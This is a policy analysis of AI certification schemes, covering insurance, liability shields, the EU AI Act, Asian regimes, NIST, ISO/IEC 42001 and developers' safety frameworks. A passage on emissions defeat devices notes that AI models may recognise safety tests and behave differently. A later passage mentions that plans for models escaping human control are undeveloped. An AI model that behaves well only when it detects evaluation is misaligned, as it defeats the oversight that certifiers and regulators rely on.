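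BSI offers the audit of a company's operational controls for AIUC certification (*AIUC Agentic AI Certification*). In October the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, announced a joint service with AIUC that pairs the certificate with SOC 2, a widely used report on a company's security controls (Bramwell, 2026, in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

If a fault appears at a random time and the next test finds it, it goes unnoticed for an average of six months with yearly tests but only six weeks with quarterly tests. An agent that changes every week would still go through about 13 versions between quarterly tests, so the scheme also needs retests after major changes.

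In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser identifies weaknesses in the certification. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor chooses which agent, tools and data the audit covers. The vendor also chooses the auditor. AIUC writes the standard, approves the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available.

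AIUC's help with fixing gaps is another conflict of interest, because a company that helped design a safeguard may be reluctant to fail it. For this reason, ISO/IEC 42006 bans certifiers from advising clients, but the ban does not apply to AIUC-1.

AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would hurt their own insurance business. This gives AIUC a strong incentive to certify carefully if it pays the claims, but a bad certificate costs it much less if it earns a commission on another insurer's policies.

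Quarterly testing also doesn't cover every hazard equally well. AIUC-1 includes controls to stop AI systems from helping with biological and chemical weapons, but Zeltser notes that documentation alone can satisfy some of the safety and societal requirements. The latest quarterly results can be useful to a company buying a customer-service agent, but a government should not treat the certificate as evidence that the underlying model is safe from misuse by terrorists.

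### What gives a certificate force

A certificate has the most force when a company can't sell its product without one, as with the riskiest medical devices. Developers then have to cooperate, but certifiers come under great pressure to approve because a refusal can keep a product off the market. A government that requires certification before sale needs enough qualified evaluators first, or backlogs will determine which products reach the market.

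It is easier to start with government purchasing. American law requires federal agencies, with some exceptions, to buy products that carry the ENERGY STAR label or meet similar efficiency rules. An agency could likewise require a minimum grade and assurance level for the AI systems it buys. Such a requirement would influence a company that sells coding agents to ministries, but not one that sells companion chatbots to teenagers.

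Insurers can make certification worthwhile for companies that no regulator covers. In January 2026 Verisk, which supplies standard policy wording to American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI. A business whose ordinary policy has such an exclusion may need separate cover, and the insurer selling that cover can ask for a certificate. If claims averaged $25,000 a year for each certified AI agent and $40,000 for each uncertified one, the insurer could offer a discount of up to $15,000, and a certificate that cost less than the discount would pay for itself. But insurers do not yet have enough years of claims data to calculate that difference reliably.

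### Protection from lawsuits

Fathom, an AI safety non-profit, proposed rewarding certified companies with protection from some legal risk. Under the plan, described in Axios' *Bill spotlight*, companies would volunteer for certification by an independent verification organisation and would have to meet a heightened standard of care in a particular area, such as children's safety. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, helped to develop the idea.

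Fathom backed California's SB 813, which would have set up such a scheme but stalled in 2025. The bill would have given certified developers a defence in lawsuits over personal injury and property damage. Fathom planned to bring back a refined version in 2026, with changes to the type of legal protection.

Legal protection could attract developers to certification where legislators are unwilling to make it compulsory. Courts have decided few cases about harm from AI, so developers can't be sure what counts as reasonable care. With a published standard, they would know in advance. NTIA's *Market Development* (2024) suggested that legislators could encourage companies to take part by linking certification to liability protection. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's co-founder, told Axios that certified companies would create less risk than the industry standard, though some risk would remain.

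The main objection to protecting certified developers from liability is that it gives them less reason to do more than the standard requires. Suppose a developer faces a 2% chance each year of having to pay $500 million in damages, an expected cost of $10 million. An extra safeguard costs $3 million a year and halves the chance, which saves an expected $5 million, so the developer buys it. If a certificate removes the liability and the standard doesn't require the safeguard, the developer saves money by leaving it out. The expected harm is then twice what it would be with the safeguard, and the victims bear the cost.

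American courts usually treat compliance with a safety rule as evidence of reasonable care, but not conclusive proof, partly because rules go out of date. This is an even bigger problem for AI. If a certificate gave legal protection, a developer might learn of a new jailbreak the week after certification and still be protected for another 11 months. The protection would also make certificates far more valuable, giving developers that choose their own certifiers more reason to look for a lenient one.

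A weaker form of protection would avoid some of these problems. Courts could presume that a certified developer took reasonable care, but let victims show otherwise. The presumption should apply only to the version the evaluator tested, and a developer that hid an incident or an important change should lose it. Victims of an accident that nobody could reasonably have prevented might still get nothing, so the law could also require developers to carry insurance that compensates these victims.

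### What grades changed for restaurants

Restaurant hygiene grades are a popular example of how a simple public rating can improve safety. In 1998 Los Angeles County began issuing grade cards for restaurants to display in their windows. A score of 90 or more out of 100 earned an A, 80 to 89 a B, and 70 to 79 a C.

Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that after restaurants in Los Angeles County began displaying hygiene grade cards in their windows, inspection scores rose and customers became more sensitive to differences in hygiene. They also found that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20% compared with the rest of California, which would be a large effect for a displayed card.

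The illness result did not hold up in a later study. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, used more hospital data and added illnesses that doctors must report. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state shortly before grading began, so illness in Los Angeles was unusually high and would probably have fallen without grading. They also found the same apparent improvement in other southern counties, none of which had changed its grading.

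The higher inspection scores are also weak evidence of cleaner kitchens. An inspector who knows that one more point will turn a B into an A may give the restaurant the point. Ho's earlier study of several cities, *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), found that nearly every restaurant in San Diego had an A, so diners could learn almost nothing from the grade.

A standards body could make the same mistake if it launched an AI scheme after a year with many serious incidents. To measure the scheme's effect, it should collect incident figures before the first grades appear and compare certified systems with similar uncertified ones.

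### Fake products and the ENERGY STAR label

NTIA used ENERGY STAR, the American label for energy-efficient products, as a model for AI certification. The programme estimates that a typical household saves about $450 a year by choosing products with the label. Some households would have bought efficient products without it, so this figure does not measure the label's effect.

In 2010 the Government Accountability Office tested the certification process by inventing four companies and submitting 20 fake products. The programme approved 15, including an alarm clock that ran on petrol and an "air cleaner" that was a space heater with a feather duster attached. It rejected two and had not responded about the other three when the test ended. At the time, the programme relied mainly on manufacturers' own claims for most products.

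The Environmental Protection Agency then tightened the rules. Since 2011, manufacturers have needed tests from a recognised laboratory and approval from an independent certification body. Certification bodies also retest a sample of products after they go on sale.

The test with fake products showed that almost nobody was checking applications, but it didn't measure how many real products with the label were inefficient. Before an AI scheme launches, its overseers could cheaply run the same kind of test by submitting a model with a known fault and false paperwork to see whether any certifier issues a certificate.

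### Cars that did better in the test than on the road

Independent laboratories can't make a test reliable once companies have learned to beat it. For years, European carmakers measured carbon dioxide emissions in a laboratory, using a fixed pattern of speeds. They could legally improve a result by using lighter versions of a model, special tyres and a fully charged battery. Buyers saw the official figure, some countries based car taxes on it, and from 2009 EU law used it for emissions targets.

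*From Laboratory to Road* (International Council on Clean Transportation, 2016) compared the official figures with fuel use on the road. Real emissions were about 9% above the official figure in 2001 and about 42% above it by 2015.

Over the same period, the official average for new cars fell from about 170 to 120 grams per kilometre, a drop of 29%. After adjusting for the gaps between official and real emissions, the average fell only 8%, from about 185 grams in 2001 to 170 in 2015, so most of the official improvement did not occur in real driving.

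Volkswagen illegally equipped diesel cars with software that recognised an official test and switched the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers found the discrepancy by driving the cars with measuring equipment on board. AI models that recognise safety tests create a similar problem for certifiers, even if no developer intends to cheat.

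The EU introduced a more realistic laboratory test in 2017 and later required new cars to record their fuel use. In 2024 the European Commission reported that petrol and diesel cars registered in 2021 emitted about 20% more on the road than in the new test. Plug-in hybrids emitted about three and a half times their official figure, largely because owners charged them less often than assumed in the test. The new test had narrowed the gap for petrol and diesel cars, but regulators needed data from cars on the road to find out how much it understated plug-in hybrids' emissions.

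## Certification by standards bodies in Europe and Asia

The European Union has long had a legal system for checking lifts, toys and medical devices, and its AI Act of 2024 extends that system to artificial intelligence. The Act has most of the parts of a certification scheme, including risk classes, committee-written standards, officially designated assessors and a mark for products that comply. It has no grades, so a high-risk system either meets the requirements or can't legally go on sale.

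### The risk classes

| Class | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Emotion recognition in offices and schools, except for medical or safety reasons | Nobody may sell or use it |
| High-risk | A tool that ranks job applicants | Conformity assessment before sale |
| Transparency duties | A customer-service chatbot | Users must learn that they are dealing with AI |
| Everything else | A spam filter | Almost no specific duties |

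General-purpose models have separate rules, which developers can follow through the EU Code of Practice.

A system can be high-risk because it is used in one of the eight areas listed in Annex III of the Act, which include biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement. It can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product, such as a medical device, that already needs an outside check under EU product law.

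A system in one of the eight areas is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. A program that converts CVs into a common format might be exempt. The provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed, decides whether the exemption applies. It must document its reasons, register the system in an EU database, and show its reasoning to national authorities on request. The rules also apply to providers outside the EU that sell there (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

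### One system's route through Article 43

If a company sells shops a camera system that guesses customers' emotions from their faces, the system is high-risk because the Act treats emotion recognition as biometrics. Article 43 determines who has to assess it.

A company that has fully applied harmonised standards, or substitute specifications from the European Commission, can either assess the system itself or hire a notified body. It must hire a notified body if the standards don't exist or if it has followed only some of them.

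To assess itself, the company checks its quality management system against the Act's requirements. It examines its technical documentation and confirms that its design process and its plans for monitoring the system after sale match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark.

A notified body would examine the same management system and documentation, but it could also demand more evidence or run its own tests. If satisfied, it would issue a certificate lasting up to four years and carry out periodic audits. A substantial change to the system requires a new assessment. Europe's accreditation bodies recommend accrediting notified bodies under ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for product certifiers, because they assess the product as well as the company's management.

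If the camera system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public market surveillance authority does the notified body's job, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 43*.

If the company instead sold a tool for ranking job applicants, it would carry out its own assessment. No outside assessor would have to examine the tool, even if it rejected 10,000 people a year. This rule covers providers of systems in the other seven areas of Annex III, whether or not harmonised standards exist.

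| System | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Biometric system, harmonised standards fully applied | Provider or notified body, as the provider prefers |
| Biometric system, standards missing or partly applied | Notified body |
| Hiring, education and other Annex III systems | Provider |
| AI safety component in a product such as a medical device | Whoever the law for that product requires, often a notified body |

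The CE mark looks the same in every case, but if a notified body took part in the assessment, its identification number follows the mark. A careful buyer can therefore tell whether an outsider was involved. A published grade and assurance level would give buyers much more information, because the mark does not show how well the system did or how deep the assessment was.

### AI inside other products

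The last row of the table is the most problematic. In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) compared the procedures in the product laws on which the AI Act relies. They found that most of these laws use procedures that legislators chose before anyone expected AI in the products. All four named authors work for Germany's national accreditation body, but the article gives their own views.

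A safety component counts as high-risk only if the product it belongs to already needs an outside assessment. EU law exempts most custom-made medical devices from outside assessment, even when a similar mass-produced device would need one. Custom-made diagnostic software whose errors could kill a patient can therefore fall outside the high-risk class. Jacobs and colleagues call this a failure of legislative design that needs urgent correction. Their criticism seems right, because the exemption depends on how the manufacturer makes the device, which has little to do with how dangerous its AI is.

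Jacobs and colleagues also found a gap in what assessors had to examine. Under the original Act, some products could pass without an audit of the provider's quality management, which matters a great deal for a system that changes after sale. The Commission's proposed amendment would have required that audit but removed the duty to examine the AI system's technical documentation. The researchers warned that some assessors could then approve a company's procedures without assessing its AI.

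Legislators avoided this in the final text. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, requires both the management audit and the checks on technical documentation. It also confirms that manufacturers can still avoid using a notified body where the product law allows, if they apply harmonised standards covering both the product's ordinary requirements and those for AI.

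### What the harmonised standards add

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but testers need a method and a limit to check this. The Commission asked the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to supply the technical detail. Their joint AI committee drafts the standards, and national standards bodies comment and vote on them. Once the Commission publishes a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows the standard complies with the parts of the Act it covers. Providers can use other methods, but must then show that these are good enough.

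Two of the drafts matter most for how a provider runs its business. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard.

- prEN 18286 covers the quality management system that Article 17 of the Act requires, including who is responsible for compliance, how the provider controls design changes and how it handles incidents.
- prEN 18228 covers risk management under Article 9. A provider has to identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and judge whether the residual risk is acceptable.

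ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation set its own objectives, whereas the European drafts start from the legal duties and the people a system could harm. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) notes that ISO/IEC 42001 certification does not establish compliance with the AI Act.

In October 2025 prEN 18286 became the first draft standard for the AI Act to reach public enquiry, the stage at which national bodies collect comments. CEN and CENELEC then shortened their procedures, hoping to finish the main standards by the end of 2026. A finished standard gives a presumption of compliance only when its reference appears in the Official Journal. In July 2026 the EU still described the standards as delayed.

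A published risk management standard may still let each provider of a hiring tool choose its own limit for wrongful rejections, so a legislature or regulator should set a maximum.

### Why the EU postponed the high-risk rules

The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

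The European Commission had proposed a postponement because member states were late to designate authorities and assessment bodies, and because the standards and guidance were missing. It found in its consultations that these delays could prevent the rules from taking effect properly. The final law gives much the same reasons, and adds that keeping the original date would have raised companies' costs without justification.

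A country needs a notifying authority before it can approve notified bodies. This authority checks that an assessment body is qualified. It then reports the body to the Commission and the other member states, as Bundesnetzagentur's *Notification* describes. The deadline for choosing authorities was August 2025. By 17 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, nine of the 27 member states had designated both a notifying authority and a market surveillance authority. Another 12 had taken some steps, and six had designated no authority.

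The European Commission's *Article 35* page sets out the Commission's duty to publish a list of all notified bodies. Probably very few have been designated under the AI Act so far. Most countries had not appointed both authorities by June, and the codes that describe which kinds of AI a body may assess became law only in late July.

In October 2025, the European association of medical device assessors had already warned that too few organisations could review devices containing AI (Taylor, 2025, *Euro Roundup*). Under the Omnibus, notified bodies for medical devices and certain other products can also assess the AI in them for 18 months from 27 July 2026, if their earlier approval covered specified requirements on matters such as independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. This helps avoid delays, but some of these assessors may know little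 about AI despite their expertise in the products.

The postponement also leaves a large gap for systems already on sale. If a provider sells the first unit of a model before the new date, it can keep selling identical units afterwards without an assessment. A company could launch its emotion-recognition cameras in November 2027 and keep selling them to shops for years if it didn't change the design significantly. This rule is reasonable for lifts, where old designs are well understood, but for AI it rewards companies that rush products out before the deadline and may discourage safety improvements that would count as a significant change.

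### The dispute over self-assessment and private standards

Critics object to how much of the Act's enforcement rests with private organisations. Providers assess most Annex III systems themselves. When a notified body is involved, it is usually a private firm under contract to the provider. Jacobs and colleagues say scholars have often criticised this arrangement. Regulated companies also have the staff and money to help write the standards, while groups representing workers or people who face discrimination have far less of both.

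The standards include moral choices as well as measurements. *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default* (2024) quotes the international committee behind ISO/IEC 42001 as working to "create an ethical AI-enabled society". The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in 2021 that the real rule-making under the AI Act would happen in standardisation. Voters can't remove the members of a standards committee. A job applicant wrongly rejected by a hiring tool may have to buy a standard to learn what the developer was supposed to do.

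The argument against compulsory outside assessment is that it would cost more and that there aren't enough assessors. If Europe had 3,000 hiring tools and 20 notified bodies that could each assess 30 tools a year, the first round would take five years, and many tools would change before they were assessed. Small providers would find it hardest to pay. Under the Commission's general guidance on product law, legislators should choose the least burdensome procedure that suits the product and its hazards, and ordinary product law has allowed self-declaration for decades.

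Defenders of self-assessment can also point out that market surveillance authorities can investigate a system on sale, demand its documentation and order changes. But many countries had not appointed these authorities by the summer of 2026. Faults in a hiring tool are also harder to notice than faults in a kettle, because a rejected applicant has no way of comparing their rejection with thousands of others.

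Self-assessment is therefore acceptable for a small tool only if somebody regularly checks a sample of the results. The Gujarat trial suggests picking that sample at random and not letting the provider choose or pay the checker. A notified body should examine the hiring tools that handle the most applications, since examining a few large providers would use much less of the available capacity than examining the whole market.

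### Trials on real systems

Few organisations have published a complete trial certification of an AI system. Autischer and colleagues carried out one on the emotion-recognition model for *RIOT*, an art installation in which a film changes with the viewer's facial expression. They used a catalogue of questions and criteria from the German research organisation Fraunhofer.

Their first attempt, on the original software, had found faults that they couldn't fix because nobody was maintaining it any more. For the new trial they rebuilt the model, assessed it, improved it and assessed it again:

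| Measure | Rebuilt model | Improved model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.9% | 68.2% |
| Average confidence | 27% | 78.7% |
| Entropy (higher means less certain) | 1.38 | 0.53 |

The model chooses between anger, fear, calm and surprise. If it scored all four equally, its confidence would be 25% and its entropy would be the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.39. The rebuilt model came very close to this. It usually scored one emotion slightly higher, and that emotion was right a little over half the time. Running the model revealed these nearly equal scores, a problem that was not apparent from the accuracy figures in the documentation.

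Autischer and colleagues are only partly right to treat the increase in confidence as an improvement in reliability. If 78.7% is the improved model's average confidence across the test images, the model is overconfident, because it is right only 68.2% of the time. A shop that trusted its high scores would be misled more often than the scores imply. A certification standard should require confidence to match accuracy, not simply to be high.

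The improved model passed on reliability and fairness. Its accuracy was 69.8% for women and 66.2% for men, and the largest gap between racial groups was 7.85 percentage points. The researchers considered these gaps acceptable. They used software to label the race, age and sex of the people in the photographs, so errors in those labels could have hidden or exaggerated a gap.

For people aged 70 and over, accuracy was 45.6%, below the overall minimum of 60%. The researchers couldn't find more training images and accepted the result because older people were not the installation's main audience. They acknowledged that other uses would require a fix. Any certificate would have to state this limit prominently, or a shop with many elderly customers might rely on the certificate.

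The trial covered two of the catalogue's six areas. The researchers left out the other four, including data protection and human control, partly for lack of time. Leaving out data protection is a serious omission because the system films faces. The researchers did not report how long the work took. The model they assessed was their own reconstruction, which may behave differently from the original.

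Even a perfect result would not have satisfied the AI Act. Autischer and colleagues point out that the harmonised standards are missing and that the Fraunhofer catalogue can't replace them. Without those standards, Article 43 would also require the provider of a commercial version of this system to use a notified body instead of self-assessment once the high-risk rules apply.

Autischer and colleagues cite an earlier pilot in the financial industry, which Brogle, Kallina, Sargeant and colleagues (2025) describe in *Context-specific certification of AI systems*. It appears to be the same pilot that the Standards Council of Canada ran with ATB Financial, an Alberta bank with about 800,000 clients. Brogle and colleagues propose third-party certification of individual systems as a stopgap until legislation catches up.

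The Canadian pilot had two parts. The accounting firm EY assessed how the bank managed AI, using a draft of ISO/IEC 42001. The Responsible AI Institute, a non-profit with its own certification scheme, assessed a system that suggests topics for staff to discuss with each customer. The institute adapted its questions to the system, reviewed the bank's documents and scored the answers, with help from a testing company. The system received a provisional certificate, according to the RAI Institute's *Responsible AI Certification Scheme Successfully Piloted with SCC, ATB and FAIRLY AI*.

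The Standards Council of Canada's *AI accreditation pilot lessons learned report* (2024) describes checking whether the bank knew about all the AI it was using as the most significant challenge for both the bank and EY. Models can arrive inside accounting software, through a supplier, or because an analyst in another department has downloaded one. An auditor who inspects every model on a list can still miss one that was left off. The bank also found it hard to make sure that its suppliers developed their models responsibly.

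Other problems were easier to fix. The institute removed or changed about five of its roughly 100 questions. Participants disagreed about what words such as "bias" and "organization" meant, and couldn't always tell which evidence was required. EY also faced an obstacle because accountants' code of conduct may conflict with the way ISO assessments work.

The bank completed a Canadian government questionnaire on the impact of AI before and after the management assessment, and its score for reducing risk rose. This is weak evidence that certification makes AI safer, because there was no comparison bank, the participants knew what the exercise was for, and the score is based on the measures an organisation reports, not on harm to customers.

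The assessors were not fully independent either. EY worked out controls that helped guide the bank towards compliance, which the Standards Council of Canada says a certifier would not normally do. The institute could not coach the bank during the pilot, but the bank was one of its members and had built its AI practice with the institute's support. Neither organisation's public account includes the hours or cost of the assessments, which another bank would most need to know before deciding whether to apply.

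### China, South Korea, Singapore and India

Asian governments have tried several other combinations of public rules and outside checks.

| Place | Who defines the categories or grades | Who checks | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Legislators set the classes; CEN and CENELEC write the detail | Provider or notified body | Yes, once the high-risk rules apply |
| China | Regulators and a national standards committee | Provider or a firm it hires, then the regulator | Yes, for many public generative AI services |
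| South Korea | Legislators and the science ministry | Private certifiers | No, but the law encourages it |
| Singapore | Government and a foundation it set up; no official grades | The company or an outside tester | No |
| India | A government telecoms standards body | The company or an outside auditor | No |

China comes closest to requiring a test before release. A company whose public chatbot could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China. China has no single law like the AI Act. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) lists separate rules on generative AI services, labels for AI-made content, human-like chatbots and AI agents.

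The tests come from the national cybersecurity standards committee (TC260). Under its 2024 requirements for generative AI, the provider must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and draw at least 1,000 at random. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it ought to answer. In 2025 the committee's work became a national standard, which is formally voluntary but is companies' clearest guide to what the regulator expects.

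The refusal rule is good because a model could otherwise pass by refusing everything. But a pass mark of 90% allows 100 bad answers in 1,000, which would be far too lenient for requests for help with weapons. Some forbidden answers are political opinions that would be lawful in Europe, so a Chinese pass is not directly comparable with a safety grade elsewhere.

TC260's governance framework of September 2025 separately outlines how to grade the risk of AI systems, based on where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely it has spread. These three factors are a more complete basis for a risk category than use or computation alone, but the framework is guidance, and companies don't need a certificate for each grade.

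South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, places extra duties on "high-impact" AI in fields such as healthcare, hiring and lending. An operator decides whether its system qualifies and can ask the science ministry to confirm. Operators of high-impact AI must try to obtain certification before launch, but they may launch without it. Public agencies should give priority to certified products when they buy high-impact AI. The Telecommunications Technology Association, which writes standards and tests products, already offers a certificate for trustworthy AI.

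The Korean law relies on government purchasing to create demand for certification, and it gives certifiers time to gain experience before anyone depends on them to keep dangerous products off the market. Its weakness is that a company with a poor system and no government customers can decline to apply.

Singapore has concentrated on working out how to test AI. AI Verify, which the government launched in 2022, combines a list of governance questions with software for testing fairness, robustness and explainability. A company can run it on its own computers and share the report with customers. AI Verify has no pass mark, and the government does not guarantee that a tested system is safe. Singapore's label for internet-connected devices, by contrast, has official levels.

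In 2025 the AI Verify Foundation ran a pilot that paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. They tested applications in use, such as tools for hospitals and banks, not just the underlying models. The pilot produced practical advice on choosing tests and has since become a permanent programme. It was a good way to develop methods, but its results can't show how safe the whole market is because participants volunteered and chose what to submit.

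India's scheme is the closest to a graded risk rating, but it covers only the risk of bias, not other risks such as poor security. In 2023 the Telecommunication Engineering Centre, part of the communications ministry, published a voluntary standard for assessing and rating the fairness of AI systems. An assessor estimates the risk of bias, chooses measures and limits suited to the system, and tests it. The organisation can do this itself or bring in an independent auditor. A lender could use the ratings to compare two credit-scoring tools if the assessors used the same measures and limits for both.

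The World Internet Conference study compares 24 countries, including South Korea and Singapore, on 22 indicators of how ready they are to govern advanced AI. About two-thirds had relatively stable arrangements for setting and updating standards. A little over 40%, or at least ten countries, had such arrangements for independent verification and ongoing compliance checks, and fewer than 40% had them for adversarial testing and safety audits.

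This fits the European experience, where writing the law was easier than finding people to apply it. The figures are rough because the researchers judged published arrangements without testing whether they worked. Several AI companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, also contributed to the report. The World Internet Conference says the results should not be used as a ranking.

Fewer than 30% of the countries, or at most seven, had stable arrangements for recognising one another's certificates, settling disputes and enforcing decisions across borders. Recognition would spare a company paying for the same test twice, but it makes sense only where the hazards and limits match. A European authority could reasonably accept a Singaporean laboratory's measurements of a hiring tool's error rates, but it would still have to decide for itself whether those rates were low enough.

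## Voluntary frameworks compared with certification

AI developers in the United States work mostly under arrangements they can legally decline. The table compares the main ones with a certified grade. The federal arrangement of 2026 has two rows because it consists of an executive order and a separate accord with companies.

| Arrangement | Who sets the bar | Who checks | What the public sees | What follows a failure |
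|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified grade | Standards body | Accredited outside evaluator | Risk category, grade and assurance level | The certifier refuses, suspends or withdraws the certificate |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | The organisation using it | The same organisation | Whatever it chooses to publish | Usually nothing |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | ISO and the IEC for procedures; the organisation for its own limits | A certifier the organisation pays | The certificate and its scope | Corrections, then suspension or withdrawal |
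| Developer's safety framework | The developer | Mostly the developer | The framework and selected results | Mostly up to the developer |
| June 2026 executive order | The director of the National Security Agency | Federal agencies | Nothing about the tests themselves | No public penalty |
| White House accord | The companies | An internal team and an auditor each company hires | No required report | The board should make sure staff fix the problem |

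### NIST's four functions

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It divides the work into four functions, which a company with a hiring tool might carry out like this:

- **Govern:** name the people responsible, including someone who can withdraw the tool.
- **Map:** record what the tool is for, whom it affects and how it could harm them.
- **Measure:** choose tests, such as comparing rejection rates for men and women, and track the results.
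- **Manage:** decide which risks to tackle first, then fix the tool, accept what remains or stop using it.

The functions break down into 72 narrower outcomes. One is that the organisation decides and documents how much risk it will tolerate, but NIST does not set the amount. A company could achieve this outcome by documenting that it will tolerate its tool rejecting qualified women twice as often as qualified men, even though this would probably break discrimination law.

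NIST doesn't certify anyone against its AI Risk Management Framework, so a vendor that advertises its "alignment" with the framework is judging its own work. The framework is still a good checklist for a company that wants to manage risk and doesn't know where to start.

Legislators can give the framework some force by referring to it in law. A Texas law in effect since January 2026 can protect a company that finds its own violation through an internal review, if the company substantially complies with NIST's edition for generative AI or a similar framework. Such references make the framework's content more important, and a president can change it. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change.

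### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate lets a company claim

ISO/IEC 42001 adds an outside check. It lists 38 controls on subjects such as impact assessment, data quality and suppliers. The company decides which apply and justifies leaving out the rest in a "statement of applicability". An auditor reviews the documents, then interviews staff and samples records to see whether they follow the documented procedures. The company cannot be certified until it corrects any serious gaps.

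A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 may claim that a named certifier has found its AI management system, within a stated scope, to meet the standard. It may not claim or imply that a product such as its chatbot is certified, so ISO/IEC 17021-1 bars companies from putting the certifier's mark on a product or its packaging. The phrase "ISO certified" is also wrong, because ISO writes standards and does not issue certificates.

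Buyers usually see the certificate but not the audit report. They should ask for the scope and the statement of applicability, since a company can certify the division that builds its customer-service tools and leave out the one that trains its largest models.

### OpenAI's capability levels

Developers' safety frameworks come closer to the hazards that worry governments most. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in the version of April 2025, tracks three kinds of ability and defines two levels for each:

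| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in making a known threat | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without people |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without people |
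| AI self-improvement | Equals giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, or sustains progress at five times the 2024 pace |

A model goes through these steps:

1. Staff run automated tests. If the results suggest that the model may have reached a level, they can run deeper ones, such as trials with human experts.
2. An internal Safety Advisory Group reads the results and judges whether the model has reached High or Critical.
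3. For a High model, staff must show before release that the safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model needs safeguards during development too.
4. The group makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides. A committee of the board oversees the process and can reverse the decision.

The levels are risk categories. The process ends in a decision about whether to release the system, and it gives buyers no grade to compare with a rival's.

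OpenAI applied the scale cautiously in July 2025, when it treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. But it also reserves the right to relax its requirements if another developer releases a High model without comparable safeguards, whereas a kettle certifier would not allow more leakage current because a competitor's kettle was less safe. To relax its requirements, OpenAI would have to announce the change and judge that overall risk would not rise meaningfully.

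### How the frameworks score

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 study from SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company's score on each criterion, the researchers gave quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion:

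| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The researchers acknowledge that the scores are low partly because they compared a young industry with much older ones. The gap between a typical company's score and the peer ceiling is harder to excuse, because at least one company had already adopted each practice that the ceiling counts. A typical company could therefore have tripled its score by copying its competitors.

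The largest gap was in governance, which needs no new science. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero, and only Anthropic described such a role in detail.

Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most scored close to zero on looking for risks not yet identified. Plans for handling a model that escapes human control mostly described research still to be done.

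These scores measure written commitments, not the safety of any model. A company might have excellent safeguards despite a vague framework, or might ignore a detailed one. The criteria come from earlier work by one of the study's researchers, and other experts might weight them differently. The study is good evidence that the frameworks give an outside evaluator little to test.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

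From 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pausing training or release if it could not put the required safeguards in place. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and commits the company to publishing regular risk reports. Anthropic said it would still delay development if it believed both that it was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

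Anthropic's main argument was that if one developer stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It also said that tests often could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that a single company might be unable to achieve some of the strongest safeguards.

The argument about competition is weak for deliberate misuse. A criminal can already choose the model with the weakest safeguards, so a pause by a careful developer would hardly change what the criminal can get. The argument is stronger for research and influence, because a company that stopped would lose revenue and some of its say over future rules, and its safety researchers would lose access to the newest models.

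But every developer can make the same argument, and if they all accept it, nobody pauses. A legal requirement for a certificate would weaken that argument because competitors in the same market would have to stop too. It would not bind a developer abroad that didn't sell in that market, so it would only partly address Anthropic's concern.

### The June executive order

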